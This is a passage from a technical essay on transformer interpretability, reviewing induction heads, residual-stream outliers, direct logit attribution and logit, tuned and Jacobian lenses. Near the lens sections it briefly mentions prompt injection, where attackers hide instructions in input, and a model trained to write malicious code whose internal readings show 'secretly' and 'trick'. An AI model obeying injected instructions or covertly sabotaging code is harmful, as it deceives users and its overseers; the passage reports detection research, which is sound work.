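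The rule works for any pair of tokens, whereas a skip-trigram is tied to particular ones. Elhage and colleagues showed the heads following it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is useless. A single layer of heads can't apply the rule in general, because each key there describes only the token at its own position. (If position vectors stay in the stream, a two-layer model can also find the right place by a position-based method.)

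### A product in the wrong order

To find out which heads worked together in one two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for every pair of an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$. For K-composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read from the directions in which the earlier head writes. The team then subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

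Their diagram showed only one kind of significant composition, from a single previous-token head to some of the second-layer heads. They concluded that most of the other heads were not involved in composition and could be treated, roughly, as more skip-trigrams.

The diagram was wrong. These matrices are large, but each is a product of much narrower ones, and the team had written a library that reordered such products to save computation. For some quantities this is allowed. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. Their Frobenius norms can differ, as a small example shows:

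$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1. The library applied the reordering to the norm anyway. The team wanted

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \rVert_F$$

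and got either

$$\lVert W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2\top} \rVert_F \quad\text{or}\quad \lVert W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} \rVert_F.$$

In both wrong products, the earlier head's $W_V$ is next to the later head's $W_Q$. The result therefore also depends on whether the earlier head moves the same kind of information that the later head's query uses. An induction head and its previous-token head meet that condition because both use token identity, so the faulty score picked out exactly this pair and hid other kinds of composition.

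In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model has more composition than the team had thought. The bug affected no other diagram. The team had separately used eigenvalues to check that induction heads match and copy tokens, and the reordering is valid for eigenvalues.

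Olah conceded the point before the correction appeared. In the discussion of Shlegeris's four strings, he wrote that "we misunderstood the induction heads we were studying". The team had picked this model as the simplest case of composition they could find. Olah did not think the mistake reflected their general understanding of induction heads, and the 2021 text supports him. It calls the link to a previous-token head the "minimal way to create an induction head" and mentions two-layer models that match further back.

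### Testing the two-step account

By early 2023 Redwood Research had tested the minimal account on its own two-layer model, which had eight heads per layer, LayerNorm and no MLP layers. The researchers used causal scrubbing, a method that starts from a claim about which inputs matter to each part of a model. They then replace all the other inputs with activations from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model's predictions should barely get worse.

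*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* first identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from their attention patterns. The researchers measured the model's loss only on texts ending in tokens after which repetition helps predict the next token. The average loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

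In the minimal account, an induction head's values and queries come only from the token embeddings, and its keys come only from what the previous-token head copied from the preceding position. Together, these three claims recovered 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The team then refined the account several times.

| Account tested | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
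|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal two-step account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1: all first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2: as 1, with queries and keys using the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3: as 2, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4: as 2, with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
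| 5: as 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Some of what the minimal account misses is a predictable change to each token's vector, which is hardly a new mechanism. Many first-layer heads cause this change by attending to their own position or to other copies of the same token. The induction heads have adapted to the changed vectors, so feeding them bare embeddings disrupts the matching even if their rule is still "find the same token". The disruption is greatest in the queries, which also improve most when the refinements restore the change.

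Other parts of the gap suggest a richer rule. Including the last three positions raised the total from 62% to 76%, which fits a head that attends more to places where several tokens match, such as both " D" and "urs". The previous-token head also does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it attends from "ve" to "I" and skips the apostrophe.

These percentages aren't true fractions, and they can fall below zero or exceed 100%. When Redwood applied the same method to a model that checks whether parentheses balance, an explanation that scored above 70% still predicted worse than a constant guess would have. The 35% score shows that the minimal account leaves out inputs the heads rely on, in a model much like the one it came from, but it doesn't show that the two steps make up a third of what an induction head does. When the Redwood team asked some of Anthropic's induction-head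 researchers to guess the figure, their answers were roughly right. The people who worked on these heads apparently never thought the minimal account was complete, though many readers did.

### Two meanings of "induction head"

Circuits are much harder to trace through the weights of a large model, because it has many attention layers with MLP layers in between. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore changed the definition of an induction head to one based on its behavior on random tokens repeated in the same order. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

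A head can pass this test whatever mechanism it uses. Researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in two-layer models, but for large models they had mainly a behavioural score. Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months on interpretability research at Redwood, wrote *Some common confusion about induction heads* because many people Variengien talked to had missed this distinction and believed researchers had also worked out the mechanism in large language models. Writers introducing the subject often describe the two-head circuit and then say it may account for most in-context learning, without noticing that the second statement is about heads identified by behaviour.

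Variengien also doubted that a head's behaviour on random tokens reveals much about what it does on real text. Random text removes every pattern except repetition, so a head with a more complicated function may use repetition instead. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that pass the test but also attend to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence, even when the word order differs. The test can also miss heads. A group that included Variengien found heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant text but score low as induction heads.

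Olah disagreed about how far this undermines the idea. He had looked at many random examples and believed that most induction heads are at least mainly induction heads, though he had not checked this rigorously. He compared the refinements to learning that a supposed golden-retriever detector in an image model really responds to floppy ears. The detector still does one thing, even though the first description of it was wrong. On this view, Redwood's results improve the description of induction heads and don't show that the heads do many unrelated things. The translation heads fit this view fairly well, since they too find a match and copy what comes next. The heads that depend on distant text but fail the test are a different problem, because no one had established what they do.

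The two-head account remains the standard introduction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains it using the sequence ABCAB and adds that the mechanism "becomes more complex" in larger models with MLP layers.

### How much in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads might perform most of the in-context learning in large models. They meant a looser form of the rule, in which the head matches the current token to something similar earlier in the text and predicts something similar to what followed. To test the idea, they studied 34 transformers during training and ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times.

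Much of their evidence concerns timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and only medium and correlational for large models.

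Olsson and colleagues distinguished two common meanings of "in-context learning". Most researchers mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They chose this measure because they considered it more general, and they expected it to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks.

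*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, as measured by this loss difference. An ablation that damages ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that only the earlier text can help predict, so the gap between early and late tokens may widen while the model as a whole gets worse. The effects of ablating several heads also don't simply add up, since an MLP layer might normally rely on two heads but work well enough with one of them.

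*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) directly compared the two meanings in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. The models have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and all have MLP layers. Besides induction heads, the paper examined function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

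To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the example answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and inserted the recorded output into the model as it processed them. If that made the correct answer more likely, the head got a high function vector score. They classed the top 2% of heads by this score as function vector heads, and the top 2% by induction score as induction heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related, and in most models the function vector heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile.

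That relation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they left the function vector heads intact, this difference almost disappeared, and in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random ones. Ablating function vector heads while leaving induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the gap in favor of function vector heads widened with model size.

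The result was reversed for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. In the larger models, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than random ablation.

The 2022 hypothesis does not hold for few-shot learning, the ability that interests most people, because that depends mainly on function vector heads. Induction heads do contribute to the loss difference, but no one has shown that they account for most of it in large models. The small models misled researchers mainly because they were small and because the measure did not track few-shot learning. The missing MLP layers were not the main problem, since the two kinds of head mattered equally in the 70-million-parameter model, which has MLP layers.

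In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise, which explains why the timing looked so convincing. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and accuracy kept improving. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism may help a model learn the more complex one. They also consider that some heads may do both jobs, but this would not explain why function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. They had not tried preventing induction heads from forming during training, which would test the first explanation more directly.

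*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used ablations to show the same division in three more models. But models that reuse their layers, or that gain layers during training, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

Even for plain copying, the heads that pass the behavioural test are only part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. The five heads that passed the test accounted for 60.8% of this improvement. A larger group of heads, identified as connected from the weights alone, made redundant contributions that testing heads one at a time missed.

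MLP layers also matter for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the smallest Pythia model, ablating the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. The copying therefore needs more than the two heads in the diagram, but because an MLP layer does many things, the result doesn't show that this layer performs the copying.

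### Partial matches

Another common simplification in theoretical work on induction heads is to assume that the head attends only to exact matches, so that it counts what followed earlier occurrences of the same context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) showed that trained heads interpolate n-grams, which is more useful.

They generated sequences in which the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities of the next one, with different probabilities for each sequence, so that a model has to infer them from the sequence itself. They then proved that a two-layer attention-only transformer can make the prediction

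$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}},$$

where $s$ runs over earlier positions and $n_s$ is how many of the $k$ tokens before position $s$ agree with the $k$ most recent tokens. The number $\beta$ depends on the size of the head's weights. (In the general version, each of the $k$ places has its own $\beta$.)

Suppose $k = 2$, and the current pair of tokens has occurred once before, followed by X. At four other places, one of the two tokens matches and Y comes next. At ten more, neither token matches and Z comes next. With $\beta = 2$, the prediction is 58% X, 31% Y and 11% Z. With $\beta = 10$, it is 99.98% X, which is almost the same as the exact-match rule. When exact matches are rare, the softer rule is usually better, because one earlier occurrence is weak evidence of what comes next. Statisticians built similar smoothing into language models decades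 before transformers.

A BOS token provides a second kind of smoothing. If the head always gives that token some weight, and the token supports all continuations equally, the effect is like adding a constant to every count. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the head matches contexts exactly, and the constant is 1. If the current context has appeared once before, followed by X, then X gets a probability of 2/6 and each other token gets 1/6. Without the BOS token, X would get a probability of 1.

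D'Angelo and colleagues trained several models on such data, with five tokens and contexts of two. A standard two-layer transformer with LayerNorm and an MLP layer learned the same circuit as the simplified version, in which first-layer heads copy the last two tokens forward and a second-layer head spreads its attention over full and partial matches. Removing the MLP layer and normalization therefore did little harm to the theory in this setting. The misleading assumption was that attention is all or nothing. The result also fits Redwood's finding that the induction heads in its model used the last three positions, though data with five tokens are very different from natural text.

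### Two heads or twenty-six

In a task called indirect object identification, a model reads a sentence in which two names appear and one of them is repeated, and it should continue with the other name. Research on the task usually uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the tests that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports, GPT-2 Small gives the right name 79.7% of the time.

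Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Several heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads use this information to keep the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads do the task as the whole model does, whether any were missing and whether each was necessary. The tests broadly supported the explanation but also revealed gaps.

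This circuit also illustrates Variengien's warning. Two of the name movers and two of the induction heads are in the top 10% of GPT-2 Small's heads on both parts of the behavioural test. These four heads look alike on repeated random tokens, but in this task the induction heads' output reaches the name movers through the S-inhibition heads.

A far smaller model can solve a version of the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLP layers or normalization on sequences such as "John Mary John", placed between a BOS token and an end marker. The six names used allow only 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names present a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads and the same total number of parameters was always right.

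One head attends to the first two names and writes roughly their sum (correct plus incorrect), while the other writes roughly their difference (correct minus incorrect). When the model adds the two outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels out, leaving the correct one. Skip-trigrams can't express this, for much the same reason that they fail on Shlegeris's strings.

Even this small circuit is easy to misdescribe. Adhikari reports that the difference head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names appears only once. No head in a one-layer model can do that on every input. The query always comes from the same end marker, so a position's score depends only on the position and the name there. The first two positions therefore have the same scores in "John Mary Mary" as in "John Mary John", and the ratio between their attention weights can't change to favor John in the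 first case and Mary in the second.

The pattern can still appear in an average over many inputs. Suppose the head ranks the six names and attends to the higher-ranked name in each sequence, or to that name's second occurrence if it appears twice. In half of the sequences it will attend to the name that appears once, and in the other half to the second occurrence of the repeated name. The names compete for attention, as tokens do in Shlegeris's example and Greenspan's trained heads.

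Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models have to do many other things. That may be true, but the toy model shows only that the task doesn't require several steps in this reduced form. It is not evidence that GPT-2 Small uses the two-head method, or that its 26 heads do unnecessary work. In the toy data the names always appear in the same three positions, while GPT-2 Small has to find them anywhere in a sentence. When Adhikari removed the position vectors, the two-head model's accuracy fell to about 70%. Training also covered all 60 sequences, so none were left to test the circuit on.

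Toy models also differ in the method they learn. A version with two layers and one head in each did about as well, but its second head depended on the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%. Removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by only 27%, although induction heads rely mainly on this path (K-composition).

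Olah was wary of explanations that rest on narrow sets of examples, and said he might prefer a toy model to a study of a real model on one narrow task. An explanation of a toy model is more likely to be true of that model, but it is uncertain how much of it applies to larger ones. Adhikari does not establish how long or varied the sentences in indirect object identification can become before two heads are no longer enough.

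## The residual stream described as a shared linear memory

An induction head in the second layer works only because it can read what a previous-token head wrote in the first. Layers communicate through the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues described as a channel whose dimensions act like "memory" or "bandwidth". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, still introduces the stream as a "shared memory" for all the layers.

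The description combines three claims:

- Layers only add to the stream.
- Information in the stream persists until some layer deletes it.
- No coordinate is special, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behaviour.

All three are correct as algebra, but researchers drew wrong conclusions from them about what training produces. They expected the coordinates to look alike, but in trained models a few have enormous values. They also relied on methods that work well only if what an early layer writes is still in the stream after the last layer, in a form the output matrix can read.

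### What is exact and what is a guess

In nearly all current language models, each layer normalizes a copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, so the addition is exact. The 2017 transformer instead normalized the stream itself after each addition, which rescales everything already there. Apart from normalizing the copy, layers in current models also read the stream linearly, which is why Elhage and colleagues could measure composition between heads by multiplying the heads' weight matrices. They call these products virtual weights.

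If a head writes a vector $f$ to the residual stream, $f$ is a term in every later sum, but a later layer can cancel it by adding $-f$. The stream is then the same as if neither had written anything. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that trained models do this, though how often is an empirical question. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Some neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote roughly the negative of what they read. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these components perform "memory management", though perhaps only in some contexts.

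The rotation argument takes one line. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Replace the stream $x$ with $Rx$, every matrix $W_{\text{write}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{write}}$, and every matrix $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}R^{\top}$. Each layer then reads

$$W_{\text{read}}R^{\top}\,R\,x = W_{\text{read}}\,x,$$

exactly as before. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates causes no difficulty. LayerNorm does treat coordinates individually, but the neighbouring weights can absorb both $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean.

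So every trained model has countless rotated versions that behave identically, but in practice training is more likely to produce some of them than others.

### Coordinates with extreme values

If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature would be spread over all $d$ of them, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would add about 2.8 to a typical coordinate. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

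Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. They worked with a 200-million-parameter model that had 1,280 coordinates, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers. They also used kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, which needs no threshold:

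$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

If the coordinates are arbitrary, the numbers in a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates are such draws, with a standard deviation of 1, and one more equals 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the recorded vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as expected if the extreme values are tied to particular coordinates.

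LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers, since it treats coordinates individually and the 2021 equations leave it out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one scale for all coordinates. The new model predicted text just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme, so LayerNorm's treatment of individual coordinates was not the cause.

The team next suspected rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and adding a large number to a small one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated about this. To test it, the team rotated all the matrices of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss rose slightly, by much less than it varies between models trained from different random starting points. This also confirmed that the rotation claim holds for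 a real trained model, even with rounding.

Rounding might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation for each. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. But after the vectors were rotated back for the layers to use, they again had extreme values in the model with the shared rotation, and only slight outliers in the model with separate rotations. The outliers apparently develop when many layers work in the same coordinates and reinforce one another's bias toward those coordinates.

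By elimination, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally blamed Adam, the usual optimizer for training transformers. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its path depends on the choice of axes. For example, if the first gradient is (3, 4), gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step changes them equally. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step is parallel to the gradient, as gradient descent's is. They cautioned that they had not ruled out another cause.

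Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the explanation directly by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which makes a similar adjustment for each weight) and about 3 with gradient descent. The model trained by gradient descent was also the worst at predicting text, so it may have had no outliers because it had learned less. Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that keeps its running estimates in rotated coordinates. This variant removed the outliers without making the model worse, which is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes causes them.

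They found, too, that these outliers are separate from the habit many heads have of attending to the first token. A modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing almost ended the habit, but outliers remained at all positions. (The most extreme values, at the first token, may be related to it.)

It is less clear whether the outliers are useful. Kaul and colleagues suspected that they represent nothing in the text, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. But Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced outliers in the last layer of many modern models to a simple strategy of always predicting common words. When a common word would be wrong, the other coordinates counterbalance the outliers. Both findings can be right, since Adam may explain why this strategy lies along a few axes, while its usefulness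 explains why it persists.

The false expectation therefore came from ignoring the training procedure. Adding LayerNorm back to the 2021 equations would not have corrected it.

### A head whose output later heads remove

Direct logit attribution gives a component full credit for what it wrote, even if a later component removes that contribution. The two components then get large credits of opposite sign.

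Suppose the stream has two entries, the final normalization scale is fixed at 1, and the logit of "bottom" minus the logit of "top" equals twice the first entry plus the second. An early head writes (4, 2). A later head reads this vector and writes −0.9 times it, and the other components together write (0.5, 1).

| Component | Writes | Direct logit attribution | Logit difference if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
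| Early head | (4, 2) | +10 | 2 |
| Later head | (−3.6, −1.8) | −9 | 12 |
| Others | (0.5, 1) | +2 | 1 |

The credits add up to 3, the correct logit difference, so the total doesn't reveal a problem. But ablating the early head lowers the difference only from 3 to 2, because the later head then has nothing to remove. The early head's net effect is therefore 1, a tenth of its credit. The later head's credit matches the effect of ablating it, since nothing in the example depends on what it writes.

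Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with MLP layers and LayerNorm. To measure how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

They ran the model on 300 samples of its training data and tracked what fraction of each component's output remained in the stream. For one first-layer head, L0H2, the fraction was about 1 just after the head wrote, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

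Heads might write in that direction for reasons unrelated to L0H2. To check, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from what the third-layer heads could copy, but left it in the stream for everything else. The ratio after those heads was 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the heads reading what L0H2 had written. Later components removed some more.

They then took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples, and compared the credit L0H2 received for the difference between them with the credit received by the heads that remove its output. The two credits were strongly negatively correlated ($r = -0.702$). On average, the removing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution, counting only the part of their output that came from reading L0H2.

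The researchers also constructed four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. They picked four tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour, and for each wrote a prompt in which that token is the natural next word. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ends with "either on the top or on the", and the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Another ends in "university at Michigan", which the model continues with "State". Direct logit attribution gave L0H2 substantial credit in all four cases.

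But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt, its credit for "bottom" hardly changed, so it can't have computed the answer from the prompt. The same replacement drastically changed the credit of the other top-scoring heads.

Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with interventions and testing prompts that have different correct answers, since a constant preference for one word then tends to average out. They studied one head in one small model and chose the four tokens to produce misleading results, so their study shows that direct logit attribution can give large credit to a component with almost no effect, but not that this is common. The 2021 paper had already suggested that components delete one another's output, so the error was not caused by something missing from the teaching model.

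Removal may be widespread in large models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured the cosine of the angle between each layer's output and the stream it adds to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing something, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. The cosine was mostly positive in the earliest layers, then largely negative until around the middle of the model, where it abruptly turned positive. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this turning point as one way to compare how much of their depth different models use.

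The cosine is a much cruder measure than the projection ratio, because it doesn't show what a layer removes or which component wrote the removed content. Csordás and colleagues note that it misses new features when a layer writes them while erasing old ones, and that it may be unreliable when features overlap. A few outlier coordinates could also dominate the cosine.

Their other experiments raise doubts about how much the layers share this memory. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the current prediction but had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on predictions for later tokens. Layers in the second half seem mostly to adjust the current prediction independently, while those in the first half build more on one another's results.

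### Reading the stream before the last layer

The logit lens applies the output matrix to the whole stream at an intermediate layer $\ell$, as if the model had to predict the next token there:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x_\ell).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and showed that in GPT-2 the predictions it gives at successive layers approach the final one fairly steadily. Because layers only add to the stream, the final stream equals $x_\ell$, the stream at layer $\ell$, plus everything the later layers write. The logit lens treats the sum of those later writes as zero. It also assumes that a direction in the stream has the same meaning at layer $\ell$ as at the end, which addition does not guarantee.

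*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

The lens also systematically favoured some words over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much probability distributions differ. The same comparison between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, gives only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias makes it risky to interpret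 its readings across layers as a model gradually updating its beliefs on evidence, since a rational agent's beliefs should not shift in a predictable direction.

The lens is biased partly because what later layers add doesn't average to zero. If they usually raise the logit of "the", for instance, the lens will underrate "the" at every earlier layer. The stream's statistics also change with depth. In Pythia 12B, two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the stream from then on. Even when these are excluded, the pattern of variation drifts steadily from layer to layer.

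The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained these to match the model's own final predictions rather than the correct next token, so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts the model itself doesn't use. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Directions in the stream that influenced the lens's predictions also tended to influence the model's when ablated. The most direct safety application was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. The sequence of tuned-lens predictions often revealed such attacks with nearly perfect accuracy.

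A learned lens can introduce its own errors. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers the tuned lens mostly predicts very common words, while the logit lens mostly predicts words outside the thousand most common. The paper considers the logit lens's early readings hard to trust. But it also checks whether the tuned lens's training caused the pattern, because that lens could produce common words through $b_\ell$ alone, whatever the stream contained.

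### Tests across many models

Some researchers use the logit lens to change what a model says. One method, DoLa, compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favours the tokens whose probability has grown most, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in later layers. The original results covered only the first Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families.

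On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false but plausible answers, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and found a likely reason. Correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities in early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing late layers with early ones did little to tell them apart.

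These curves don't show when a model works out the answer, because they too come from the logit lens, and the answer might be present earlier in a form the output matrix can't decode. The lens also gave strange readings for Gemma 2 9B, where the top token had a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Taken literally, this would mean the model was almost certain of the next word from the start. Da Silva and colleagues noted that this model had learned partly by imitating another model, but could not establish that this was the cause.

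Readings from late layers are safer to rely on. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that logit-lens predictions began to approach the final one only around the middle of the model. This alone could mean that the model's prediction forms there, or only that the stream becomes readable there. The layer-skipping results favour the first explanation, because the second half of the model did little except adjust the current prediction.

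For some purposes the choice of lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can be used to explain closed ones, repeated an analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant change. The paper calls this check exploratory because each lens was trained only once and the check covered few layers.

Introductory material has begun to include these caveats. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

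Anthropic's more recent correction, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained matrix with a measured one. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the stream would affect the final stream at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t.$$

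The Jacobian lens then passes $J_\ell x_\ell$ through the final normalization and the output matrix. The tuned lens estimates the model's next token, whereas the Jacobian lens lists words the current state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output. In a model Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

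*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents these readings as a tool for safety audits, but they are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over many contexts, it can also miss a use of the stream specific to one prompt.

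## Leaving out normalization when measuring what a component does

Direct logit attribution can give a wrong answer even when no later component removes anything, because it holds the final normalization scale fixed although the component being measured helped set that scale. Elhage and colleagues had set this factor aside as a "variable scaling" and, in a footnote, called it "a constant scalar", which is true only for a single vector.

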